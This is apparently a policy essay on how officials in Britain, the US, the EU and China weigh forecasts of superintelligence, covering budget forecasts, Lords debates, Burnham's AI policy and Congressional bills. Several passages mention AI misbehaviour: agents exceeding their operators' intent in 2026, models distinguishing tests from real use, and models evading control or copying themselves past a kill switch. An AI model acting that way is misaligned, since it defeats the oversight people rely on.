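The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the nonpartisan agency that prepares economic and budget projections for Congress, included an effect from AI in its February 2026 baseline. CBO expects AI to raise productivity growth by 0.1 percentage points a year, according to the think tank AEI, which would make output in 2036 about 1% higher than it would be without AI (Fortune, 2026). CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects that total growth will average 1.8% a year from 2027 to 2036. Trump administration officials had been projecting much faster growth of 3–4% for 2026, Lawder and Cowan reported for Reuters.

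Britain's equivalent, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), projected in November 2025 that underlying productivity growth would rise only from 0.7% in 2026 to 1.0% in 2030, according to Moore's *OBR Cuts UK GDP And Productivity Growth Forecast*. Bloomberg's *AI May Help Britain's Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour* (2025) reports that the OBR also said AI could lift productivity growth by as much as 0.8 percentage points within ten years. The OBR called the effect highly uncertain and expected most of it in the second half of the decade. The forecast in its *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), published in October, ends in 2031–32, so on that schedule much of the benefit would come after the period the Treasury is budgeting for.

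These numbers seem to show that official economists give superintelligence almost no chance. Suppose superintelligence would raise yearly growth by 10 percentage points, from 1.8% to 11.8%. After ten years, the economy would be three times as large instead of about 20% larger. If CBO's forecast were a probability-weighted average of all possible futures, a 1% chance of those 10 extra points would add 0.1 points to it, which is CBO's whole allowance for AI. The forecast would therefore give superintelligence a probability of at most 1%, and less if ordinary AI added anything.

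This limit is somewhat looser if superintelligence arrives late. If it were present only in the last of the ten years, it would add an average of one point a year over the decade, and an allowance of 0.1 points would then be consistent with a 10% chance of that happening.

A bigger flaw in the inference is that official baselines are central cases, not probability-weighted averages. A forecaster might see an 80% chance that AI adds 0.1 points and a 20% chance that it adds 10. The average is about 2.1 points, but the most likely outcome and the median are both 0.1, so a forecaster who publishes a central case will publish 0.1. Someone who reads only the table can't tell this forecaster from one who thinks superintelligence is impossible.

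The OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) explains that its central forecast is conditional on no positive or negative shocks, and superintelligence would be an enormous shock. CBO (2026) projects what would happen if current laws on taxes and spending generally stayed the same, which they surely wouldn't if the economy tripled. Its economic forecast covers developments only up to 3 December 2025, so it leaves out AI developments in 2026.

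A forecaster's optimistic scenario is a better guide to what it considers possible. The OBR's figure of 0.8 points would nearly double British productivity growth, but it is less than a tenth of the effect in the example. That is consistent with a very useful technology, and suggests that the OBR was not planning for superintelligence even as an outside possibility. The scenario still doesn't give a probability, and an official who says that either agency judged the companies' forecasts unlikely is attributing to it an opinion it hasn't published.

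Some economists think CBO's allowance for AI is too large. *美国生产率增长非AI驱动* (2026), Huxiu's (虎嗅网) Chinese digest of a study by Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, estimates that federal deficits would rise by about $300 billion over ten years if productivity growth fell 0.1 percentage points short of the forecast. It also warns of up to $2.2 trillion in extra borrowing if the recent improvement in productivity fades. At $300 billion per 0.1 points, that corresponds to a shortfall of about 0.7 points, so most of the risk has nothing to do with CBO's small allowance for AI.

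### Output, adoption and jobs in 2026

American labor productivity has grown by 2.4% a year since 2022, compared with 1.3% from 2013 to 2019, but Luck's study gives three reasons for rejecting AI as the explanation. First, a smaller input of labor can account for the whole improvement. Second, a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco measure that adjusts for how hard firms are working their staff and machines rose by only 0.07% in the year to early 2026. Third, when Luck compared industries, six measures of AI use did not predict which ones had improved, while the hoarding of workers during the pandemic did. According to Huxiu, firms had kept staff they didn't need, and productivity rose as they let them go.

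Economists at the Federal Reserve reached a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), with analysis mostly completed in June. They find that AI's effect on total productivity appears small so far and that the recent pickup in productivity probably reflects factors that predate generative AI. Adoption is growing rapidly, but most firms use AI lightly or not at all. The effects on employment are small and mixed, with some evidence that AI has affected early-career workers and a few narrow occupations.

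This evidence supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the present. AI was good enough to solve a famous mathematical problem while most firms had barely started using it. It is a much weaker guide to 2029. Even if superintelligence were two years away, the productivity figures for June 2026 would probably look about the same, because firms would still be learning to use weaker models. Carollo and colleagues themselves think that AI is likely to have large and lasting effects on productivity, and that most of the labor market transition is still to come.

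Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, expects a moderate version of that future. *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (Feng, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, quotes his preferred forecast that productivity growth will rise from 1.5% to about 2.5% a year, not to the 10% that some in Silicon Valley hope for. That increase of about one percentage point is ten times CBO's allowance but far short of explosive growth. Furman estimates that AI has contributed perhaps half a percentage point in total since 2019.

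Furman also explains why today's figures could mislead. Some firms have hired people to work out how to use AI but haven't seen results yet, so their productivity has fallen. Most firms haven't seriously begun. Perhaps 10% have learned how to use it and are gaining a lot. Economists call this pattern, in which results get worse before they improve, a J-curve. Weak figures now could still be followed by strong ones, even if the models never improve again.

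AI's effect on jobs is even harder to judge. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told Feng that AI had not yet had a substantial effect on employment, and that technology companies blaming it for layoffs were making excuses for having hired too many people during and after the pandemic. His favorite counterexample is radiology, where software can now read scans but hospitals want more radiologists because each one can handle more images.

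One economic effect of AI has come quickly. Companies are spending so much on data centers that they have driven up the prices of memory chips and other inputs, enough to raise headline inflation, according to Carollo and colleagues. Much of that spending is a bet on future demand, so expectations about AI are affecting the economy before AI itself has done much to raise output. A central bank can't ignore those expectations just because its staff find them premature. Kevin Warsh, who chairs the Federal Reserve, has emphasized AI's promise for growth. Mihov thinks cutting interest rates in the hope of an AI miracle would be too optimistic.

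How much these statistics should reassure officials depends on their jobs. Sarma and colleagues suggest that policy for workers can respond to observed changes in the labor market, while safety and security measures should follow what AI systems can do. A labor ministry can reasonably wait for better employment data, but that data would not help an agency that defends power stations from hackers.

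### China's emphasis on adoption

China's official policy prioritizes diffusion. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan, published in August 2025, calls for using AI throughout industry, science, public services and daily life. It aims for more than 70% penetration of AI agents and smart devices by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. A country could meet these targets for use without building the world's most capable model.

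*AI leaders clash over safety fears* (Martindale, 2026) reports that when the heads of American AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026, Chinese authorities and the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia dismissed their concerns as fearmongering. A pause made little sense to Beijing, which was trying to put AI into nearly everything within four years. Beijing may also have suspected that the American companies wanted to preserve their lead.

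None of this shows when Chinese leaders expect superintelligence. If AI turns out to be a normal technology, the country that adopts it most widely should gain the most, so adoption is the right priority. If superintelligence arrives in 2029, a country full of AI agents and data centers would still be better placed than one without them. Beijing called the warnings fearmongering, but it still discussed rogue AI agents with Washington that same month.

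## Officials who say the date cannot be known

An official may also decline to choose among the forecasts because nobody knows when superintelligence will arrive, or whether it will. Officials who take this view think government should measure what AI can do, prepare for several futures and revise its plans as evidence comes in. They have to reject both Amodei's forecast of one to two years and Krishnan's claim that imminent AGI had been "effectively proven wrong", so their view differs from disbelief, though it is easy to mistake for it.

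British ministers took roughly this position in early 2026 and had to defend it three times in nine days in the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of Parliament.

### Three exchanges in the House of Lords

On 26 January Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked how the government planned to regulate the development of superintelligent AI. Baroness Lloyd, a junior technology minister, replied that people still disagreed about what superintelligence meant and "whether it is achievable". According to Hansard, the official record of Parliament, she also said that AISI had reported a sharp rise in AI's abilities over 18 months and thought they would almost certainly keep growing. Existing regulators would continue to police the uses of AI in their own fields, such as medicine and data protection.

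Three days later Hunt proposed an international moratorium on developing superintelligence. He argued that companies were racing because each feared the others, and that no country would gain by losing control of its own military systems. He said governments had agreed treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons in times at least as tense. Lloyd answered that "we cannot be sure how AI will develop" over the next five, ten or 20 years (Hansard, 2026). She wanted "evidence-based foresight" and cooperation with other countries, and argued that Britain would be safest if it helped build the technology.

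The peers who opposed a moratorium mostly had other reasons. Baroness Neville-Jones thought a moratorium was highly desirable but impossible while Trump was president. Lord Tarassenko thought nobody could enforce it. Lord Markham feared that a one-sided moratorium would let North Korea or al-Qaeda build superintelligence first, though Hunt had proposed an international one. Al-Qaeda is also an unlikely competitor, because developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

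On 3 February Baroness Berger asked the government when superintelligence would arrive. Lord Leong, answering for the government, said that some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030. Berger thanked him for indicating that superintelligence was "expected to emerge over the course of the next couple of years", although he had not said that. A few minutes later Lord Ranger, a Conservative who had co-founded an association of AI businesses, told the House that most experts expected it between 2040 and 2045, and Leong did not correct him or Berger (Hansard, 2026).

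| Speaker | Whose view | When |
|---|---|---|
| Lloyd, 29 January | The government's | "We cannot be sure" |
| Lord Clement-Jones, 29 January | "Many experts" | Within five to ten years |
| Leong, 3 February | "Some experts" | By 2030 |
| Berger, 3 February | Her reading of Leong | The next couple of years |
| Ranger, 3 February | "Most experts" | 2040 to 2045, "if at all" |

None of them named a survey.

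### Do most experts say 2040 to 2045?

Ranger may have been thinking of the 2023 survey of AI researchers described earlier, whose median answer gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047. His dates are close to that, but the survey doesn't support his claim, because a median shows only that about as many answers fell before 2047 as after it, not that most fell within any particular five years. Ranger also spoke of "the singularity", which the survey question did not mention.

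A researcher who gives a 50% chance of arrival by 2047 could also give a 20% chance by 2030. Leong's statement that some experts thought 2030 possible was therefore compatible with the survey. A government that heard only "2047" would miss the chance of a much earlier arrival, which mattered most to it.

The survey was also more than two years old when Ranger spoke. Sarma and colleagues report that its median date was 13 years earlier than that of a survey held only a year before, so the earlier median was 2060. They add that different wording can shift the answers by ten to 15 years. Central estimates from prediction markets and models based on computing power fall in the 2030s. Ranger could accurately have said that the typical researcher in 2023 gave even odds by 2047, and that most other methods now pointed to an earlier date.

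Lists of famous names are not much more helpful. In the moratorium debate, Tarassenko placed the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton among those who think superintelligence is close and the AI researcher Yann LeCun among those who think it is far off, with Amodei between them. But Amodei had written that same month that powerful AI might be one to two years away, and a forecast could hardly be much earlier than that.

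This evidence partly supports Lloyd, because an estimate that moves 13 years in one year is too unstable to plan a budget around. But the surveys, markets and models had all moved toward earlier dates, and Sarma and colleagues think this agreement strengthens the evidence even though every method has serious flaws. An official can consistently say both that the date is unknown and that 2030 looked more likely in 2026 than it had in 2022.

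### How the International AI Safety Report treats timelines

On the day of Berger's question, an international group of scientists published the second *International AI Safety Report*. Governments had asked for the series at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and leads its more than 30 writers. Over 30 countries and international organizations nominate experts to comment on the drafts, and the published list of nominators includes China but not the United States. AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also review the text, and AISI provides part of the secretariat. The writers control the content and make no policy recommendations.

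The contributors disagree with one another about the speed of AI. Tom Davidson, who modeled how AI might take over AI research within a few years, belongs to the writing group, and so does Sayash Kapoor of *AI as Normal Technology*. Hinton and Arvind Narayanan are both senior advisers. These people could hardly have agreed on a date for superintelligence, and the summary doesn't offer one. Instead, Bengio and colleagues call three paths to 2030 plausible:

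- Progress slows or stops, for example because developers run short of data or energy.
- Progress continues at its current rate.
- Progress accelerates dramatically, for example because AI begins to speed up AI research.

They treat other disputes the same way, setting out each side's view and listing the missing evidence. On jobs, for instance, they report that some economists expect new work to replace what AI takes over, while others think employment and wages could fall sharply. Readers learn what the disagreement is about, but not always how many experts are on each side or how sure they are. "Plausible" could mean a 5% chance or a 40% chance, and a finance minister would treat those very differently. For more precision, this edition also includes numerical forecasts made with the Forecasting Research Institute.

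Policymakers face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma", because AI's abilities change quickly but evidence about their effects takes time to collect. Governments may lock in ineffective or harmful rules if they act too early, but may leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence. Amodei gave the risk of acting too early as his reason for asking for so little regulation in 2023. The risk of waiting is growing, because models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so dangerous abilities might go unnoticed until after release.

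A yearly report is also slow for this subject. The writers used evidence published before December 2025. By then, AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. If the length of those tasks triples every year, each edition will be badly out of date before the next one appears. The team publishes shorter updates between editions. But Sarma and colleagues think governments will need to follow many indicators continuously if the biggest changes come in the late 2020s.

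Tarassenko brought up the new report in the Lords that afternoon and asked for a commission of experts on superintelligence. He said the report had found AI improving "more quickly than anticipated", which is stronger than the executive summary's "rapidly but unevenly". Leong answered by describing AISI's tests.

### Planning without a date

Scenario planning is a common way to prepare for an event whose date nobody can predict. Planners describe a few possible futures and work out what each would require. They look for measures that would help in several of them, and they decide in advance which events would show that a particular future was arriving.

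Bengio and colleagues present four scenarios for AI in 2030 developed by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. The scenarios range from stagnation to an acceleration in the rate of improvement. They differ in how fast AI progresses, so none is specifically about superintelligence. If it came by 2030, it would presumably come in the fastest scenario. An official who chose the middle of the range as a safe compromise would therefore not be preparing for superintelligence.

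Suppose a government is considering three measures. It starts protecting hospital computers against hackers now, because existing models already help attackers and the protection is worthwhile even if AI stagnates. It also starts building a team to test new models, because the team will take years to build and will be useful if AI keeps improving. Income support for millions of displaced workers would be needed only if AI advanced very fast, and it would be expensive to introduce by mistake, so the government drafts the law and sets it aside until an agreed event occurs.

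Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should revise the assumptions behind their longer timelines if AI either completes several-week software projects without human help or automates more than half of AI research. They also advise planners to spend more time on inconvenient scenarios. People tend to settle on futures that are comfortable and seem probable, and plans made for a hard case often work in an easier one.

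Scenario planning depends on someone being committed to act when a warning sign appears. Leong told the Lords that AISI tested models against "clear red lines", including deception and the ability to copy themselves without help. He did not say what the government would do if a model crossed one. AISI could do little by itself, since it had only advisory powers and tested models under voluntary agreements with the companies. In early 2026, Britain had defined some of the warning signs that scenario planning needs, but ministers had not told Parliament how the government would respond to them.

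### Uncertainty as a reason to wait

The main objection is that officials can use "we cannot be sure" to justify doing nothing indefinitely. Baroness Foster accused the government of a "wait and see" approach in the January debate, and its record on legislation gave her some support. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation" of the few companies developing the most powerful models. According to a House of Lords Library briefing, a minister said in March 2025 that a public consultation would follow in due course. That December Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, said she was thinking about specific areas rather than "a big all-encompassing bill". When Hunt opened his debate, the government had published neither a consultation nor a draft law.

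Ministers also applied their uncertainty unevenly. Lloyd said nobody could be sure how AI would develop, but in the same speech she said the government was convinced it would drive "national renewal". She listed a unit investing more than £500 million in the industry and five zones for data centers. This is partly defensible, because data centers and start-ups may pay off even if AI remains much like today's, while a moratorium on superintelligence is useful only if superintelligence is possible. But compulsory testing and incident reporting would also be useful in that case, and the government had not legislated for those either.

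Clement-Jones made a more basic criticism. Regulating AI where people use it assumes that they can still control it, and he argued that this would fail with a system more intelligent than its regulators. If he is right, governments would have to regulate superintelligence while companies are developing it, instead of waiting to see how people use it.

Officials can reply that not knowing the date is a reason to prepare. In October 2025, Ken McCallum, the head of the security service MI5, raised the possibility that AI systems might one day evade human control. He acknowledged "the risk of hype and scaremongering" and said he wasn't forecasting Hollywood scenarios, but he thought it would be "reckless to ignore" AI's potential to cause harm. Ministers could also point to the work of AISI, which by January had tested more than 30 models and was supporting a £15 million program of research into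 keeping AI under control. This work gave the government more information and might produce better safeguards, but it did not oblige any company to do anything.

One proposal for acting without knowing the date came from Baroness Harding, a Conservative. She reminded Lloyd that in 1982 the government had asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to consider the ethics of research on human embryos. Warnock proposed a 14-day limit on experiments when, as Hunt later told the House, scientists could keep an embryo alive for only two days. She didn't need to forecast when they would reach 14. A comparable rule for AI might forbid any system from training its own successor without human approval, and Parliament could pass it without knowing whether such training would become possible in 2027 or 2045.

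The comparison is limited because superintelligence has no threshold as clear as 14 days, so the rule would have to name something that inspectors can observe. A British law would also do little about a laboratory in California unless other countries passed similar laws. Lloyd didn't take up the idea of a commission.

### The British position after the summer of 2026

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026. *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (Saran, 2026) reported that his new government had disbanded Lloyd's technology department. That summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI reported that AI agents had gone beyond what their operators intended.

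Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, gave Parliament the government's assessment on 7 September in *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026). He stressed that all the incidents had begun in testing or development, and that existing best practice and thorough monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented them. He also said that the affected organizations had all met their own countries' security standards. If both statements are true, the standards were too low. He announced £115 million for two programs, one on AI and biological threats and one to respond to incidents involving AI agents, but he did not announce a law on developing AI.

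The policy barely changed over the next few weeks. More than 70 members of both houses asked Burnham to support MP Alex Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence, but the government answered that this was not the right approach, as Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. When a peer asked on 11 September about international regulation of superintelligence, the reply on 28 September repeated that existing regulators would deal with most AI at the point of use (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Politics Home's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026) reported that the minister wanted a middle ground between "boomerism" and "doomerism".

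The tone changed before the policy did. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, on 12 October, Narayan (2026) spoke of crossing "the threshold into the age of super intelligence". He said that the public had heard "extraordinary predictions" from AI companies and their employees, and that the government took such warnings extremely seriously, but he did not endorse any of their dates. His model was the factory inspectorate of 1833, which was set up because earlier laws had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. It began with four inspectors for thousands of mills. He promised to legislate "wherever necessary", which was nearly the same wording as Leong's "where necessary" in February.

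The larger change came at the end of November, after a cyberattack forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline. AISI's directors had written to Burnham, and he asked them to publish the letter. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell 2026), they warned that AI's abilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control it, though they "remain highly uncertain" about this. They thought AI able to improve itself without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott 2026) notes that AISI had also found that the length of the hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling faster than before.

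In the letter, quoted by Self (2026) in *Burnham*, the directors write that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way". If so, a government that waits for clear proof will get it too late to prepare. To prepare in time, it has to act on earlier, weaker signs and accept that some will be false alarms.

Burnham read the directors' main conclusion to a committee of MPs on 30 November and said that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point", but he gave no date. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) said that AI was advancing "much faster than anyone expected", although company leaders had been forecasting rapid progress for years. Burnham set up a cabinet committee on AI with himself as chair. He also proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027, based on human control,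 openness about risks, independent checks and protection against misuse.

Ten months after Hunt's debate, the government was seeking part of what he had asked for, an international agreement on keeping AI under human control, but it still did not support a moratorium. Burnham treated uncertainty as a reason to seek an agreement before the evidence was clear, whereas in January ministers had treated it mainly as a reason to collect more evidence. He said the world couldn't wait for the G20 leaders to meet in November 2027. At home, he asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help in evaluating their models, but he did not announce a law requiring transparency or evaluations.

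## Officials who accept the forecasts and want to act on them

Ben Buchanan was President Joe Biden's special adviser on AI until January 2025. That March, he gave the journalist Ezra Klein an interview, which the New York Times published as *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*. Buchanan said the White House had been "building a foundation for something that was coming". He had not expected it to arrive while Biden was president, and he thought the next administration would have to deal with it for the sake of national security and the economy.

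Buchanan thinks transformative AI is likely to arrive before the end of the decade, according to Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*. Buchanan may expect AI to be capable of transforming society about as early as Amodei does, even though this forecast sounds later, because the transformation would take time.

### Buchanan's case for preparing early

It is hard to accuse Buchanan of sales talk because, as Klein pointed out, the big AI labs weren't paying him to say that AGI was coming. Belshaw's *Heaven is high, and the emperor is far away* gives this as one reason the interview was interesting. Buchanan's job also gave him access to information that the public lacked. An order Biden signed in October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

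Buchanan's account shows that someone with good access and no salary from the labs found their forecasts credible, but it doesn't show that he is right. An official who learns about AI mostly from the companies can repeat their mistakes in good faith, and outsiders can't check what Buchanan learned in confidence.

The best argument for preparing early is that governments are slow. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. More than five years later, on 31 July 2026, the EU launched a new 38-person team to rein in AI companies (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks*). An official who sees a 30% chance of powerful AI within three years, and waits until the chance looks more like 90%, may have only a few months left, which is not enough time to pass a law or hire people to enforce it.

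Buchanan's critics had several complaints. Klein was frustrated that people told him perhaps the most transformative technology in history was two or three years away, but struggled to explain what governments should do about it. Marcus, in *Ezra Klein’s new take on AGI*, agreed that AGI would matter a great deal but thought Klein was far too certain that it was imminent. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that belief in AGI gives governments an excuse to neglect what AI is already doing to people. It also argues that both Biden and Trump made the US government the "chief enabler" of American AI companies.

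The last complaint is fair when officials use the forecasts mainly as a reason to help American companies go faster, but less fair when they want to test models, because those tests can also reveal faults that are already hurting people. Klein's complaint was harder to answer in March 2025 than 18 months later, when members of Congress had several bills to choose from.

### Believers in Congress

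Some members of Congress were worried well before 2026. *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website for a book about the dangers of superintelligence, collects statements by politicians of both parties. One told a committee that AI as smart as a human was "very far from science fiction", and that the latest prediction the committee had heard was one to three years. In the summer of 2025, another called superintelligence "one of the largest existential threats that we face right now". A third, noting that some experts expected the singularity within a few years and others not for decades, if ever, thought the future "too important to be left up to chance".

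These statements were selected for the website to show that politicians were starting to take the issue seriously, so they aren't evidence of how common such views were. They do show that politicians can be alarmed without accepting the companies' dates. The third speaker held much the same view of timing as Baroness Lloyd but drew a more urgent conclusion. So did Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, who gave no date when he warned in October 2025 about AI that might evade human control.

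The attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 gave Congress something more concrete to discuss. That month, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) described a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. By September, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, were promoting what appears to be the same bill.

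Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wanted a vote on their bill to set up a federal testing program. They wrote to congressional leaders that the attacks had "removed lingering doubts" about the havoc AI agents could cause, and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that warnings from employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had also revived interest in older proposals. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) explains what the main bipartisan bills would do. On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, proposed a much stricter bill.

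| Sponsors | What the bill would do | If superintelligence is decades away |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal | The Energy Department tests advanced AI for dangers, including loss of control | Still useful for testing current models |
| Lieu and Moran | Powerful models must have a "kill switch", and the Department of Homeland Security can order a shutdown | Still useful against runaway hacking agents |
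| Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Large developers publish safety plans, and states lose the power to regulate AI development for three years | Still useful, though a three-year block on state laws could do harm |
| Sanders and Casar | A permanent ban on superintelligence, and a pause on the most advanced AI until a new department writes safety rules | The ban has nothing to stop, and the pause delays useful products |

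Hawley said the administration was already doing some of this testing informally, and he wanted his bill "to put a little more process around it". Each bill has an obvious limit. A kill switch, for instance, works only if somebody notices the problem in time and the model hasn't copied itself to a computer its owner doesn't control.

### The Sanders–Casar ban

Senator Sanders and Casar accept much more of what the companies say. Sanders told reporters that if AI leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. He took their warnings at face value, whereas Trump and Vance had looked for a hidden motive behind them.

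The best argument for a ban is that, if a system able to outwit its inspectors is possible, the only safe time to stop it is before anyone builds it. Safety inspectors normally examine a product after a company has built it, which works for a car because a dangerous one can be kept off the road during the inspection. A system that could outwit them might hide what it could do, or escape before they finished. This argument doesn't depend on superintelligence arriving by 2028, but it does require somebody to recognize in advance which projects would lead there.

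The definition of superintelligence in Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill to ban it would make violations hard to prosecute. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that the definition covers any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison. A prosecutor would have to persuade a jury that a model met one of these descriptions, but experts still can't agree on a test even for AGI, which is a lower bar.

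The sponsors try to solve this by also banning "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify its own functions. Inspectors can test for such abilities, which is a big improvement. But read literally, the list might cover many ordinary products. A model that plays poker well can deceive humans, and a coding agent that rewrites its own instructions arguably modifies its own functions. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI, so the new department would presumably have to define these characteristics much more narrowly.

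Under the bill, companies would have to submit their plans to the department before developing advanced AI and get its final approval before releasing the AI to the public. Casar pointed out that companies in other industries can't set rules according to their own tolerance for risk. Some AI company employees endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. A software engineer at Google DeepMind, speaking for himself, said an "existential catastrophe" was the most likely outcome of the current path.

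The main objection was competition with China. House Speaker Mike Johnson said companies could choose to slow down, but that the United States would lose its edge under a moratorium. The sponsors want the State Department to seek an international ban, which Senator Sanders compared to Ronald Reagan's nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. That treaty shows that bitter rivals can agree on limits, but limits on AI may be harder to enforce. Inspectors could count missiles, while a data center training a forbidden model may look much like one training a permitted model. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, opposed a compulsory American pause unless there was an agreement like the one Lord Hunt had proposed in London.

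The ban had little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress. In mid-September, even the milder bills lacked enough support for a vote, and the House was about to leave for a six-week recess until after the midterm elections. Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican who rejected Trump's word "hoax", still wanted the industry to regulate itself first, with Congress perhaps writing some of its rules into law later. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised Senator Sanders and Representative Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

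### "Already next year"

The most prominent official to repeat a short forecast was Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. She began cautiously, reporting what others expected without saying whether they were right. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, delivered in Paris in February 2025, she noted that "some expect" models to approach human reasoning within a year.

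At the EU's annual budget conference on 20 May, she said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, the Commission thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050. "Now we expect this to happen already next year," she said. She had previously attributed this forecast to "some", but now presented it as the Commission's own.

AI was a small part of the speech. According to the text published by EACCNY, a transatlantic business group in New York, von der Leyen was arguing for a more flexible budget. The EU had designed its spending plans in 2019 and 2020 and committed 90% of the money in advance. Tools for moving money later were worth less than 4%. She used AI as an example of a change the planners had not foreseen.

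The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, asked the Commission for the documents behind the claim and got an answer about three months later. L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech*, an Italian article that links to the reply, reports that the Commission cited its departments' professional knowledge and the scientific literature. The article lists four experts the Commission named: Amodei, Altman, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Yoshua Bengio.

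On 10 November 2025 the ICCL published an open letter in which 73 scientists asked von der Leyen to withdraw the statement (MLex, *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement*, 2025). In the letter they mention only the three chief executives, whose claims they dismiss as marketing that serves profit and ideology and isn't based on "empirical evidence and formal proof". *AI a velká očekávání (4)*, a Czech blog post by peberanek (2025), reproduces the passage.

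The two accounts don't contradict each other, because the letter never says its list is complete. The Commission most likely named all four, and the scientists left out Bengio. He has won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, and chairs the International AI Safety Report. He was also the only one of the four who did not run a company that profits from high expectations of AI. Leaving him out made the Commission's sources look more one-sided than they were, although a list with three such executives out of four was still poorly balanced.

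CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims* reports that the scientists asked the Commission to retract the claims, assess such claims rigorously in future, and get independent scientific advice. They worried that officials who believed the industry's marketing would be bad at regulating its products or deciding which ones to buy. More than 200 people signed the appeal within a week.

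RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment* reports the Commission's reply that it was not predicting human-level AI for the following year, only pointing out that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested. A spokesperson said, "Responsible planning is not guessing the future, it's preparing for different scenarios." That principle is sensible, but in May von der Leyen had said what "we expect" and when, rather than presenting a range of scenarios. Her statement is consistent with the reply only if an AI can approach human reasoning while remaining well below human level.

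The ICCL then complained to the European Ombudsman, which investigates EU institutions, that the Commission had used ChatGPT to write its answer without saying so. L'Indipendente reports that the evidence included a link associated with ChatGPT. If an official did use ChatGPT to find sources for the answer, the Commission may have collected some of them after the speech. Those sources would show how the Commission defended the claim in the autumn, but not necessarily why von der Leyen made it in May.

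### How the prediction turned out

Von der Leyen's prediction for 2026 came true, on the natural reading of her words. By that summer AI had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, and by September OpenAI was saying that its agents did more work than its human researchers. A system that can do this has at least approached human reasoning, and has far surpassed it in parts of mathematics. Scientists called her statement "inaccurate" in their letter, a judgment that now looks wrong. The Commission had backed away from the prediction less than two months before 2026 began.

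If von der Leyen meant that AI would reason as well as people about everything, her prediction was at best premature, because the strongest models of late 2026 could still misread a picture that a child would understand. But she said only that AI would "approach" human reasoning, which is a weaker claim than saying it would match or exceed it.

The comparison with 2050 was the weaker half of von der Leyen's claim. That date is close to the median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, but the survey asked when AI would outperform humans at every task, which is a much higher bar than approaching human reasoning. If the Commission's "2050" came from surveys of this kind, she was comparing an old forecast of one milestone with a new forecast of an easier one. Experts had moved their forecasts earlier, but by far less than 24 years.

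The scientists were right that the Commission lacked good grounds for its forecast, even if the forecast turns out to be correct. The Commission had relied mostly on people whose companies gained from high expectations, and von der Leyen presented their view as the Commission's own without giving a probability or a definition. Better evidence was available in May 2025, including surveys of researchers and the first International AI Safety Report, published that January.

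Their standard was also unreasonable because nobody can give a "formal proof" of a forecast. Altman's financial interest is a good reason to check his claims, but it doesn't show that he is wrong. One success doesn't show that the chief executives are reliable forecasters, since someone who always predicts rapid progress will be right whenever progress is rapid.

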